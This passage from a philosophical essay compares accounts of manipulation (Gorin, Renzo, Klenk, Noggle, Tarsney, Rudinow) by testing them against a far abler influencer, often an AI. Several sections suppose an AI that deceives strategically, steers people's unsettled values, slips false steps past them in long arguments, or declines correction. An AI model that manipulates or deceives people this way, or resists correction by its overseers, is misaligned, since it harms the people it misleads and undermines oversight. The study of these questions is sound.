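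To see what ability contributes, we can also consider a scrupulous arguer of ordinary ability, who argues only for claims he believes. If his beliefs are right four times out of five, he makes a convincing case for 64 percent of true claims and 4 percent of false ones.

| Arguer | Convincing case if true | Convincing case if false | Ana's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, argues for anything | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
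| Ordinary, argues only for what he believes | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Very able, argues for anything | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Very able, argues only for what it knows | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Ana gains 0.24 from the arguer's scruples when the arguer is ordinary and 0.65 when he is very able. His policy for choosing what to argue therefore matters in both cases, but more when he is very able. An unscrupulous arguer of ordinary ability still tracks the truth without meaning to, because false claims are harder to defend and he isn't good enough to overcome the difficulty. Greater ability removes this constraint, and then only the arguer's policy can connect what he argues with what is true.

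A participant in a LessWrong discussion of persuasive AI argued that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, those conditions don't limit its power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. He noted that we often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work, so that a quiet chat is fine, raving to a mob is dubious, and weeks of sleeplessness and repetition are brainwashing. He worried that an AI might get the results of the dubious methods while using only the safe ones. Another participant asked whether effectiveness was what we minded. It seems not to be, because the scrupulous able arguer is more effective than the ordinary one when the claim is true, succeeding 99 times in 100 rather than 80, and Ana has more reason to trust it.

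She may not know whether the able arguer she is dealing with is scrupulous. If she thinks it 90 percent likely to be, a convincing case should raise her credence in the claim to only about 79 percent. It should also raise her credence that the arguer is unscrupulous from 10 percent to about 26 percent, because unscrupulous arguers produce convincing cases far more often. A scrupulous adviser would therefore have strong reason to let outsiders check how it chooses what to say.

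The example assumes that Ana can't judge the case on its merits. When she can, the policy matters less. If an unscrupulous arguer shows her a short proof and she checks each line, the theorem is true whatever his motives. Most arguments fall between a proof and a bare assertion. If the influencer were far abler than Ana, more of his arguments would probably be close to bare assertions for her, because she could check less of the reasoning.

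An unscrupulous policy doesn't always amount to manipulation either. If Ana knows that the very able arguer will argue for anything, and stays at 0.30, it hasn't misled her. It does mislead her if she takes it for an ordinary arguer and goes up to 0.63 whenever it makes a convincing case, because about 70 percent of those cases are for false claims. Barristers argue for whichever side hires them, so by design their speeches don't track guilt, and a strict reading of Gorin's account would make them all manipulators. It seems better to apply the test to the whole trial, where the jury knows what barristers do, someone equally competent speaks for the other side, and the facts make one side harder to argue. If one barrister were very able and the other ordinary, these conditions would no longer all hold, even though both would be doing only what barristers do now.

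### Intending the mistake, or not caring

Massimo Renzo's account, in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), keeps the idea of a faulty relation to reasons but adds that the manipulator intends the fault. According to the passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, so that she falls short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on her ability to act on reasons and uses it against her own efforts, rather than bypassing her rational faculties.

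The second way of falling short is a useful addition because it covers cases like Gorin's doctor, who steered a dying patient away from a treatment she didn't need by stressing that 10 percent of patients don't survive it. She may well have had good reason to refuse, but the risk wasn't that reason. The reasons that count here are the target's own, the ones she was trying to respond to, so the doctor can't defend himself by saying that she made the right choice.

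On this account, the influencer's ability matters because it affects what he intends. Suppose two senders both mention Ana's father last. One understands that she will dwell on the final sentence and give his illness more weight than it deserves, and expects the message to work that way. The other has only noticed, from hundreds of similar letters, that putting relatives last tends to keep people at home. The first intends her to fall short in this way, at least as a means to getting her to stay. The second wants her to stay but has no view about how the message works. If we read Renzo's "in order to" strictly, only the first manipulates her, and he does so because he understands her better. The account therefore depends on ability but does not collapse, since a sender who understood her perfectly could also use that understanding to stop her overrating the illness.

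I suspect many people will think the second sender is judged too leniently. He also resembles a system that learns by trial and error which messages work. Klenk drops the requirement that manipulators intend any mistake. On his account, an influencer manipulates someone if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Roughly, the manipulator chooses the method, consciously or not, because he wants that result, and would have used it even if it hadn't shown her those reasons.

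An influencer can therefore care whether the target has good reasons and still manipulate her. A parent who tricks a child into bed may care only about the child's health, but he is still manipulating her because he didn't choose the trick to reveal reasons to her. Klenk doubts that manipulation like this is usually wrong. A less comfortable example is his case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She hadn't planned to have children, and she knows exactly how the targeting works and why, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway. The advertisers would have shown her the same pictures whether or not the pictures revealed any reason to have a child.

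The same question can decide cases involving technology, such as Klenk's example of notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications are manipulative if the designers chose them to raise engagement no matter what, but not if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate. This test doesn't depend on whether the users noticed anything or on how able the designers are, so the account isn't ability-dependent in itself.

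Klenk's account counts a great deal as manipulation. The applicant would presumably have worn her good suit even if it revealed nothing about her fitness for the job, so on this account she manipulates the panel. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings will count too, because sellers seldom aim to reveal a buyer's reasons, and he replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition. This is consistent, but we still need something else to separate Zaire's advertisers from the applicant.

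Klenk is less convincing about Anne Barnhill's example of Mike, a father who repeatedly tells his daughter Janice that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. Janice cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk thinks his account correctly implies that this is manipulation. But Mike believes that Janice ought to feel very guilty about worrying her parents. If he is sincere, he may have chosen those words because they make clear to her what he takes to be a reason. He would then be wrong about the reason or its weight, but not careless in Klenk's sense.

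Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people. He wrote that most AI systems couldn't grasp causes, let alone the relation of being a reason for something, so it was doubtful that they could aim to reveal reasons. Everything such an influencer did would then count as manipulation because it had too little ability, which is the reverse of what the parity argument predicts. The premise about causes has not held up well. Researchers can now investigate whether a system chooses its words because they reveal reasons, by checking whether it would still use a method that worked without revealing any.

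Klenk's condition has a more serious gap when the influencer is highly able, because it covers only reasons for what the influencer wants, not reasons against it. Suppose there are ten considerations about the job, five on each side, and each one doubles or halves the odds that staying is the better choice. Ana starts at even odds, and all ten together would leave her there. A sender who insists on showing her real reasons for staying, and who knows two of them, moves her to odds of 4 to 1, or 0.8. An abler sender who knows all five moves her to 32 to 1, or about 0.97. Neither disregards whether the message reveals reasons to stay, since both aim to reveal them. There is some reason to do almost anything an influencer might want, so a sufficiently able influencer could steer people nearly anywhere with true and relevant reasons and never be careless. To close the gap, Klenk would have to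 require concern for the balance of reasons, which is closer to what Gorin and Renzo describe.

### Whether good reasons are always innocent

Most writers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and treat rational persuasion as harmless. Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can be wrong, and they define it narrowly, which makes their claim harder to defend. On their definition, one person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if she gets him to adopt it only by giving him reasons, he adopts it on the basis of recognising some of those reasons, and she intends all of this. They count only explicitly stated reasons, and a reason has to be a fact that really does favour the attitude, which excludes lies and flashing images. They offer these conditions as sufficient, to pick out cases that nobody would dispute.

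Daphne meets the conditions and still deceives Charles. He wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. She has just seen that it is closed, but for her own purposes wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this time, that the sign in its window lists it as open now, that today is a weekday, and that several regular customers haven't mentioned any unscheduled closure. Each statement is true and is evidence that the shop is open. Charles reasons well from them and reaches a false belief. Mitchell and Douglas conclude that she has wronged him, since she has led him into a mistake and perhaps wasted his time.

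A politician who tailors his message to each audience does something similar on a larger scale. Claudia Mills describes one who promises jobs to a hard-hit neighbourhood without mentioning his support for gay rights, then promises gay rights to a lobbying group without mentioning his cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can discuss everything at every rally. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he doesn't choose his topics by what each audience cares about most. The lobbying group may care about the research as much as about gay rights, and he leaves out his cuts because mentioning them would lose him votes.

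Online platforms let him do the reverse and choose an audience to suit the message. Mitchell argues in a separate article that choosing audiences this way makes a communicator liable to mislead people even when every argument is sound. The measured effects are small so far. Mitchell and Douglas report a study in which Facebook advertisements changed turnout in the 2018 Texas midterms by −0.04 percentage points overall, though advertisements about abortion raised it by 1.86 points among women in competitive districts. They also cite a study finding that the benefits of targeting individuals are limited and depend heavily on context. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the online environment.

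Weak reasons can do damage too. In an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, which Mitchell and Douglas describe, people learned that 97 percent of climate experts accept that humans are changing the climate. Some also saw a petition against the idea with 31,000 supposed scientists' signatures, which cancelled out the effect of the 97 percent figure. So someone can keep people uncertain without being a brilliant arguer. An influencer able to pick the most effective weak reason for each reader could probably do more than the petition did.

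Daphne and the politician have a policy like the unscrupulous arguer's. Whatever Daphne had seen at the shop, she would have made the same case or looked for a better one, so her influence fails to track the facts and Gorin would count it as manipulation. The politician decides what to leave out according to what will win votes. Tracking accounts therefore explain what is wrong with both, even though what they say is true. Greater ability would give them more true statements to choose from, but they are manipulators because of how they choose among them.

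This treatment doesn't fit other cases. Bertha has just found out she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent arguments for one of the options and presses them on her uninvited. Mitchell and Douglas think Alice lacks the standing to do this, because Bertha hasn't had a chance to think and Alice isn't close enough to her for it to be her business. Even if Alice's arguments are sound and balanced, pressing them on Bertha is an intrusion. But it would be odd to call it manipulation. Mitchell and Douglas claim only that such persuasion is wrong unless there is a stronger reason in its favour.

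George Tsai made an earlier version of the point about timing in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). He argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker does it out of distrust in the listener's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on the listener's own decision. A person who hears the answer too soon loses what Tsai calls a "purer, more direct engagement" with the reasons that matter most. Tsai accepts that advice can also come too late, and Mitchell and Douglas add that late advice may be even more insulting, because it implies that the listener has already got it wrong.

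The influencer's ability matters to Tsai's objection, though it didn't matter to tracking accounts. Between equals, the distrust is usually unfounded as well as rude. A far abler influencer might be right to doubt that Ana would weigh the job as well as it could, and it could have the best arguments ready before she had finished reading the offer. If it always volunteered them, she would never work anything out for herself, even though she would have no complaint about any single argument. Tsai's objection could therefore apply to a very large share of what such an influencer says, including advice that tracks her reasons perfectly.

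How much rational persuasion is objectionable depends on what makes it wrong. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, agrees that offering reasons can be disrespectful but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, Ana can settle the matter by saying what she wants. The abler influencer does not wrong her by giving its opinion on the first evening if she wants it then, and it can wait if she says she would rather think until Friday.

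## Trickery and the violation of norms

Gorin and Renzo focus on how an influence relates to the target's reasons, whereas trickery accounts focus on whether the influencer is trying to produce a faulty state of mind in the target. Iago is the usual example. He gets Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, to brood over a lost handkerchief that proves nothing, and to feel a jealousy that ends in murder. Othello thinks hard throughout, but Iago has corrupted the beliefs, attention and emotions that guide his thinking.

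### What counts as a fault

Noggle's 1996 account gives the most detailed list of faults, because it has separate norms for each of its three levers (belief, desire and emotion). For belief, people should believe what is true and attend to a belief only when it is relevant to what they are deciding. A manipulator can therefore mislead someone with facts she already knows, by making her dwell on a minor one or burying an important one under trivia.

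A desire should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and it should be strong enough to outweigh her other desires when she has most reason to act on it. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Christ already knows both things, but Satan is trying to make the hunger stronger than Christ's reasons for satisfying it. Conditioning also violates this norm, because it produces desires that don't depend on reasons at all.

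Lastly, an emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Hansel and Gretel are friends who eat out every week and take turns choosing the restaurant. When Hansel dislikes Gretel's choice, he sulks. She already knows what he likes, so his sulking may not change any of her beliefs, but he is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should when it is her turn.

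Claudia Mills describes manipulation in terms of reasons instead. She says a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. Anne Barnhill stays closer to Noggle but adds a condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that targets must fall short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in their own interest, or probably aren't in the circumstances.

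*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023), a doctoral thesis that defends the trickery view, gives a case that shows the difficulty with this clause. You have a friend who smokes heavily and believes in conspiracy theories. To get him to quit, you tell him that nicotine is a government drug that makes people easier to control. The lie may save his life, but it still looks like manipulation. Barnhill could answer that false beliefs of this kind typically do people no good, even if this one does. She needs that answer more when the influencer is very able. If the clause depended on how each lie would turn out, an influencer that could foresee the consequences could tell Ana any number of beneficial lies without manipulating her.

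### Whose view of the fault counts

People disagree about which beliefs are true and which emotions are fitting, so a trickery account has to specify whose standard applies. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about this.

Suppose Ana thinks her father has a 20 percent chance of coming to harm if she takes the job abroad, and the message about his health raises her estimate to 50 percent. Someone who had seen his medical records and knew about the neighbour who looks in every day would put the chance at 10 percent.

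For Noggle and Mills, whether there is a fault depends on the influencer's opinion. Suppose a friend of Ana's has heard only that her father is getting worse, and sincerely thinks that 50 percent is about right. He sends the message to give her a fear he considers proportionate, so he isn't manipulating her. The predictor knows that the right figure is 10 percent and sends the same words because a fear five times too large will keep her at home, which is manipulation. Ana's message and fear are the same in both cases, so the account is ability-dependent. Strictly, the two senders differ in what they know, and the friend would lose his excuse if the neighbour rang him before he wrote.

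This standard passes the high-ability test. An influencer that knew everything about Ana's father could still choose between frightening her and mentioning the neighbour. It would also know better than anyone which of these would mislead her, so it could not plead ignorance if it misled her.

The account might seem too lenient toward a predictor who only foresees the exaggerated fear, as Clare foresaw Ana's decision when she sent the clearest version of the message. Noggle requires an attempt to lead someone astray, but Dunstan wants to count recklessness too. His example is a busy waiter who tells a customer that the vegetable soup is suitable for vegans without knowing or caring whether it is. The soup contains butter. The waiter hasn't lied, because for all he knew his claim was true, but Dunstan thinks he has acted manipulatively. On Dunstan's revised definition, someone who intentionally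 influences another person acts manipulatively unless he intends to avoid making her fall short of the ideals.

This is demanding for a very able influencer. Every order in which Ana could read four sentences puts something last, where it gets slightly more attention than it deserves. Most people don't notice such small distortions, but the predictor foresees all of them and can't avoid them all. If he had to avoid every fault, everything he said would be manipulation, but if he only has to try, he can choose the order that distorts least and not count as manipulating her. Dunstan asks for at least some minimum effort, which suggests that trying is enough.

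Noggle's standard also requires an influencer with opinions about what is ideal for the target. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that the trickery account applies well to people who deliberately use AI to deceive, for instance to commit fraud on a larger scale, but doesn't easily cover unintended manipulation or systems that may lack intentions.

### Judging faults by the facts

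Jason Hanna thinks the facts should decide whether a mental state is faulty. By this standard, the friend and the predictor give Ana the same excessive fear, and both manipulate her if they mean to frighten her that much. The standard gives consistent verdicts in the fixed-message test. It also passes the high-ability test, because the facts about her father don't depend on how clever the sender is.

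Sincere mistakes are a problem for Hanna's standard. An ensign who honestly believed that Desdemona was unfaithful might warn Othello in exactly Iago's words. If an intention to produce the belief is enough, the standard counts him as a manipulator like Iago, although most of us would call him wrong rather than manipulative. Dunstan gives the example of masters who taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily humours. On that reading, they would all have been manipulators, and so would many sincere missionaries, because religions contradict one another and some of them must be false.

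Hanna's counterpart is a cult leader who recruits people with the usual, apparently manipulative tactics and sincerely believes that these help recruits see the truth. Noggle's standard seems to excuse him. Dunstan replies that some tactics involve a fault that the leader can't help knowing about. One example is "love bombing", which means overwhelming newcomers with affection that the members don't yet feel. The leader may believe that this brings newcomers closer to the truth about God, but he knows that it gives them a false idea of how much the members care about them, so he is knowingly causing one fault even if he does it to cure another.

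This is a good reply, but it doesn't help with a leader who has persuaded himself that his followers fall in love with every newcomer within an hour.

### Judging faults by what the target would endorse

The remaining standard is what the target herself would endorse under better conditions than those in which she receives the message. Allen Wood appeals to the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter lucidly. Tarsney (2024) develops a related idea for AI systems in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. He defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it.

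Tarsney deliberately keeps the conditions modest. He doesn't assume that the person reasons well, draws the right conclusions, or has unlimited time, so researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they decide. He rejects the factual standard because it would permit paternalism. A system that aimed to give people rationally justified beliefs might hide evidence about side effects to lead them to believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Its builders would also have to decide which beliefs and values were right.

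Suppose Ana would settle on 15 percent under semi-ideal conditions. The message moves her from 20 percent, which is 5 points away, to 50 percent, which is 35 points away. The message is deceptive whether it came from the friend or the predictor, because the definition refers only to its effect on her.

In a variant of the case, full information would raise her estimate from 20 to 40 percent, and she will stay at home if it goes above 50. A message that raises it to 55 percent isn't deceptive, because it leaves her closer to 40 than she was. But without the message she would have gone abroad, and under semi-ideal conditions she would still have thought it right to go. The message has therefore manipulated her choice while improving her belief. A sender who could control her estimate exactly would aim for between 50 and 60 percent to keep her at home without deceiving her, but his message would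 still count as manipulative under the part of the definition about choices.

Tarsney also observes that the "rough parity of intellectual and communicative capacities among human beings" limits how much we can exploit one another by subtle means. We tolerate a car maker advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation, partly because the damage is manageable. That tolerance gets riskier as AI becomes more persuasive. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), AI systems in experiments are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. Tarsney concludes that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we apply to one another. He therefore treats the loss of parity as a reason to police manipulation more strictly, whereas the parity argument implies that there is no longer any manipulation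 to police.

Tarsney is fairly optimistic that less able systems could help with the policing, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe with full information than away from it. A liar has to keep the lies consistent and may need people not to come across certain facts. He points out that Plato couldn't persuade the Syracusans to adopt his ideal state. He accepts that this advantage isn't absolute, since a hostile system might need to deceive someone only once or twice.

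In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions based on behaviour alone include simpler, less dangerous cases. On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, represents it as false, and acts as it does because it wants her to believe it and expects its behaviour to make her believe it. He uses "belief" and "desire" in such a minimal sense that even a thermostat has some beliefs and desires. His definition restores the difference between the friend and the predictor. Both kinds of definition seem useful. An AI that gives a million people the wrong idea needs correcting even if it does so innocently, but if it does so knowingly, we should expect it to look for another way to mislead them after we correct it.

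A case from Klenk shows a drawback of Tarsney's focus on outcomes. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden. Suppose there is plenty of evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart trusts only sources that support Trump. Bart also believes that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office, so Kelly appeals to that. Noggle's account counts this as manipulation, since Kelly thinks Bart has formed his belief badly. Klenk isn't sure that it is. If Bart would vote for Biden under semi-ideal conditions, Kelly doesn't manipulate him on Tarsney's definition, because the trick brought him closer to a choice he would endorse. Wood's wording seems better here, because a lucid Bart would presumably not endorse choosing presidents by their association with donkeys. The difference is important for a very able influencer. If only the outcome mattered, it could use any superstition Ana already had to steer her without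 manipulating her, as long as she would approve of the result.

### Influence without an obvious fault

Klenk is better known for arguing that trickery isn't necessary for manipulation. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat his food or he will hurt himself. In another, Taylor hates drinking but does it to keep his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. Neither Carola nor Taylor need believe anything false. In a third, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, whose justified anger puts off undecided voters.

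Noggle's account can deal with some of this. Hansel's sulking was pressure too, and the fault was the extra weight Gretel gave to his wishes. The undecided voters may be attending to the anger when they should attend to its cause. But a defender has to be careful about which norms to add. If they say that people taken in by an insincere politician have violated a norm against acting on insincere influence, Klenk replies that the account has become circular, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a norm against being manipulated.

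Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where children are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well and isn't aiming at any mistake, so Klenk regards any flaw in how they choose as a side effect. Whether it is one depends on what the manager knows. The children's thoughtlessness is part of her method if she relies on it, but not if she has merely noticed what works, like the sender who had learned from hundreds of letters to put relatives last.

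Noggle's later, broader theory, which he defended in a 2025 book and discusses in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as a faulty mental state or weakness of will (akrasia), which means acting against one's own better judgement. Pressure is manipulative when it works by inducing akrasia. Tonya may know that Irving's sulk will pass and that her plan is worth a bad evening, and give in anyway. The theory explains why trickery and pressure are both called manipulation, though they seem so different.

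It also partly avoids the dispute about standards. Tonya's choice is a mistake by her own judgement, so nobody has to consider Irving's opinion or the objective value of her plan. The mistake is the same whether Irving understood her weakness or sulked instinctively.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure operates through weakness of will. Taylor's case supports this doubt, since he may have sensibly decided that the room is worth the hangovers. So does the case of the parent whose partner gets the children excited about camping, and who then correctly judges that it is better to go. Suppose Tonya values her plan at 10 and Irving's sulking at −6, on her own scale. Giving in is then a mistake. If he also threatens to sulk at her sister's wedding, the total for the sulking might reach −12, and giving in becomes the sensible choice. The Mistake Account would then count the lighter pressure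 as manipulation but not the heavier. The heavier pressure isn't coercion either, since we could reasonably expect Tonya to put up with it.

This gap would matter more with a very able influencer. A clumsy influencer has to hope for a weak moment, but one that knew exactly what Tonya minded could always find a cost of 12, and she would give in without making a mistake.

### Selected truths and strange standards

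Trickery accounts handle the selective use of true facts better than their name suggests. In an example that Dunstan uses to discuss Mills, Bill encourages his co-worker Ben to quit by mentioning the poor management and the long commute, but not the chance that Ben will be promoted. Mills thinks that, except in special circumstances, we have no duty to present all the reasons on both sides. This seems right for ordinary conversation. But if Bill knows that the promotion would change Ben's mind, he is trying to give Ben a view of the job that he considers distorted, which is manipulation by Noggle's standard. If Bill hasn't heard about the promotion, he isn't manipulating Ben by that standard. Tarsney's definition counts Bill as misleading Ben in both cases if Ben would think it right to stay once he knew everything.

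A very able influencer always leaves out more than a neighbour does, because it knows more. If it knows a thousand relevant facts about Ana's job and she has time for twenty, it has to omit the rest. If every resulting gap in her knowledge counted as a fault it had caused, everything it said would be manipulative. But it can still choose either the twenty facts that bring her closest to the conclusion she would reach from all thousand, or the twenty most likely to keep her at home. The trickery accounts distinguish between these choices, and the influencer's knowledge makes the distinction clearer.

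The influencer's standard is harder to defend when the influencer has unusual ideas about what is ideal. Dunstan imagines a Casanova who thinks that people should believe whatever makes them attractive to the person they are pursuing. He becomes a sincere Marxist for one lover and a sincere conservative for the next, and he would talk a friend into a religion that he himself doesn't believe in to help the friend's love life. By his own standard, he is improving the friend's beliefs. Dunstan answers that the norms are objective and only their application is relative to the influencer. Beliefs should be true even if Casanova disagrees, and since he considers the religion false, he is leading his friend astray.

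That works for truth, where the norm is clear and the influencer only has to apply it, but less well for emotions. Suppose an AI accepts that fear should fit the danger, but sincerely holds that no danger to an old man justifies more than a moment's concern. If it talks Ana out of worrying about her father, it applies the right norm in a way most people would find monstrous, yet on Noggle's standard it doesn't manipulate her. We can't simply assume the AI is wrong, because a much abler mind might understand some of our emotions better than we do. So the influencer's standard still separates the AI's acts into manipulative and legitimate ones, but Ana may have no reason to care about the distinction. Her own considered standard would at least depend on whether she would endorse caring so little.

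### Goals that nobody has settled

All of this assumes that something counts as a fault. The parity argument's strongest remaining point against trickery accounts is that nothing may count as a fault in a person's long-term goals. Byrnes observes that people don't know what they want from the long-term future and are still working it out.

Suppose Ana knows everything relevant about the job and her father, and her fears are proportionate. She just hasn't decided how much living near her family matters to her compared with seeing the world. Depending on the conversation she has, she could become someone who treasures home or someone who would feel stifled there. Neither conversation has to contain a falsehood. The influencer needn't think that either outcome is worse for her, the facts don't favour one, and Ana would endorse whichever she reached. If she would stay after thinking about her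 family first but go after thinking about her career first, Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions don't help either, because they specify her information but not the order in which she considers it.

One of Byrnes's commenters compares this to a trusted translator guiding a busload of strangers around Italy. Italy is large and the trip is short, so the translator has no "true" itinerary to discover.

A baseline might supply what is missing. One candidate is Max Harms's stopgap, the values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. He has explained that he means terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, so an AI could still change someone's plans by telling her that a shop is closed. This baseline gives a verdict about Ana that is the same whoever talks to her. But it counts every change in her values against the influencer, including changes that she would be glad of,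 and friends change one another's values all the time. It also includes any bad changes that would have happened without the AI. If Ana was about to be drawn into a cult, rescuing her would count against an AI, but doing nothing would not.

The other baseline is what Ana would conclude after ideal reflection. This allows for growth, since an influencer can help her reach those conclusions sooner. But Byrnes asks whether someone with infinite time to think might go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. He also worries that an AI guided by her eventual conclusions might not accept correction from her now. Tarsney rejects fully idealised conditions because nobody can know what a person would decide under them, so anyone who claimed to know could use the claim to justify paternalism. A very able influencer could make that claim convincingly, and Ana would struggle to dispute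 it.

Reflection might settle part of the question. Suppose someone could run Ana's reflection 100 times, giving her the same information in different orders, and she decided to stay 55 times, to go 43 times, and to give her savings to a guru twice. Steering her towards the guru would then seem to be a fault, but it would be hard to say the same about steering her towards staying or going. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests combining the possible paths in roughly this way, but adds that a person's values also determine which paths should count. So the method has to assume some values, although fairly uncontroversial ones may be enough to exclude the guru.

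We can test whether the standard is missing because of the influencer's ability or because of human values by changing one and keeping the other. If the influencer is instead Ana's sister, who is no cleverer than Ana and wants her nearby, she can still talk Ana into treasuring home, and there is still no standard that makes this a fault. Parents face the same problem when they bring up a child to love music rather than football. Now suppose that the influencer is the able one again, but Ana has firmly decided that her family comes first. We can again say which messages would mislead her about how to live by that decision. The standard is therefore missing because values are unsettled, whether or not the influencer is more able than the person influenced.

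Ability does determine how much an influencer can do with the freedom this leaves. Suppose Ana faces five open questions of this kind, each with two answers she would endorse, which makes 32 possible lives. Someone who wants one particular life for her, and can push each answer the way he wants 60 percent of the time, gets all five about 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by chance. An influencer that succeeds 99 percent of the time on each question gets all five 95 percent of the time. Trickery accounts give no grounds for objecting to any of the five changes, or to the life they add up to.

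The difference between Clare and Paul still applies, though. An influencer that orders the open questions so that Ana ends up with the 32nd life is choosing her life for her, even if she will be happy in it, whereas one that raises them in whatever order she prefers is not.

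## Exploiting vulnerabilities

An influencer can settle Ana's open questions for her without leading her into any mistake, but a friend might still complain that it took advantage of her indecision. Complaints like this suggest another account of manipulation, on which manipulators find something in the target, such as vanity or a guilty conscience, and use it to steer her.

Joel Rudinow gave an early version in 1978. He first proposed that someone attempts to manipulate another person by trying to influence her through deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness of hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped pressure from his final definition because he thought it was manipulative only when aimed at a weakness that the influencer believes will stop the target from resisting.

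Suppose a manager wants a man on her team to stay late. Offering him overtime pay wouldn't be manipulation by Rudinow's definition. Instead, she tells him, truthfully, that the others will have to cover for him if he leaves. Most people could shrug this off, but she knows he can't bear to let people down and is counting on that. Now suppose another manager, who has only just met the man, tells him the same thing because he asked what would happen if he left. The man stays in both cases, but only the first manager has played on a supposed weakness.

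Because of the word "supposed", whether an act counts as manipulation depends on what the influencer believes about the target. A manager who wrongly thought the man soft-hearted would still have attempted to manipulate him. Forming such beliefs usually takes some insight, so Rudinow's definition is ability-dependent, but only indirectly. A much less perceptive manager could have heard about the man's weakness from his wife and used it in the same way.

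Rudinow also thought that few people know enough others well enough to do this often, because we hide our weaknesses from others and even from ourselves. Weaknesses, he wrote, "are rarely displayed; they are betrayed". Even someone who knows what would work may not be able to offer it. Rudinow thought these limits explained why most manipulation involves deception. Susser and colleagues quote the passage and argue that technology has since removed them. If they are right, an influencer that could see everyone's weaknesses should need to deceive people less often than an ordinary manipulator.

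### What counts as a vulnerability

Susser and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that most people share from those specific to a person. The shared ones include biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number that someone hears first pulls her estimate towards it. The person-specific ones include a person's fears, hopes, and physical and financial circumstances. The distinction isn't sharp, since personality, culture and mood can affect how strongly a shared bias influences someone. Philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie draw a related distinction between the vulnerability that all humans have because they have bodies and the kinds that depend on a person's situation.

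Two of Susser and colleagues' examples show that "vulnerability" can mean either a fault in someone's thinking or a real need. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A teenager who feels worthless may greatly overrate what new clothes would do for her, so an advertiser who reached her at that moment would profit from a fault in her thinking. The other example is a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people who are desperate for money. Someone who can't pay the rent has a good reason to want a loan, and a rational person in the same position would be just as interested in the advertisement.

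A vulnerability could therefore be a defect in how someone responds to reasons, or anything about her that someone else can use to steer her. The teenager is vulnerable in both senses, but the borrower may be vulnerable only in the broader one.

### Anything that someone can use

On the broader reading, whether a limit on Ana's memory is a vulnerability depends on who is talking to her. Suppose that when she reads a 20-step argument with one false step, she finds the false step 95 percent of the time. In a 200-step argument she loses her place and finds it only 20 percent of the time. Her neighbour can't construct a coherent 200-step argument, so this limit doesn't put her at a disadvantage when they talk. An influencer that could construct one would have an 80 percent chance of getting the false step past her, compared with 5 percent in a 20-step argument.

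A very able influencer can also use things about Ana that aren't limits. She changes her mind when someone shows her good evidence, keeps her promises, and sets off for the station when someone tells her that the train is about to leave. James, who wanted his cousin's money, relied on the cousin's willingness to follow a good argument to its conclusion. If every predictable response is a vulnerability, Ana becomes more vulnerable as the influencer gets better at predicting her, even if she doesn't change.

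The broader reading therefore does badly on both tests. It implies that a sender who can predict Ana's answer 99 times in 100 exploits her when he writes the four sentences about the job, because he can rely on her response. A sender who is right 55 times in 100 can hardly rely on it, so he barely exploits her with the same sentences. The reading fails the high-ability test because an influencer that could predict all her responses would exploit a vulnerability by telling her the time of the last train.

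Perhaps using a disposition counts as exploiting it only if the use is unfair, and telling Ana about trains is not unfair to her. But then unfairness separates manipulation from other influence, and the vulnerability only describes how the influencer got his way. The account also becomes moralised if what is unfair depends on the influencer's duties. Susser and colleagues avoid the most serious of these problems because they also require the influence to be hidden.

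### Defects in responding to reasons

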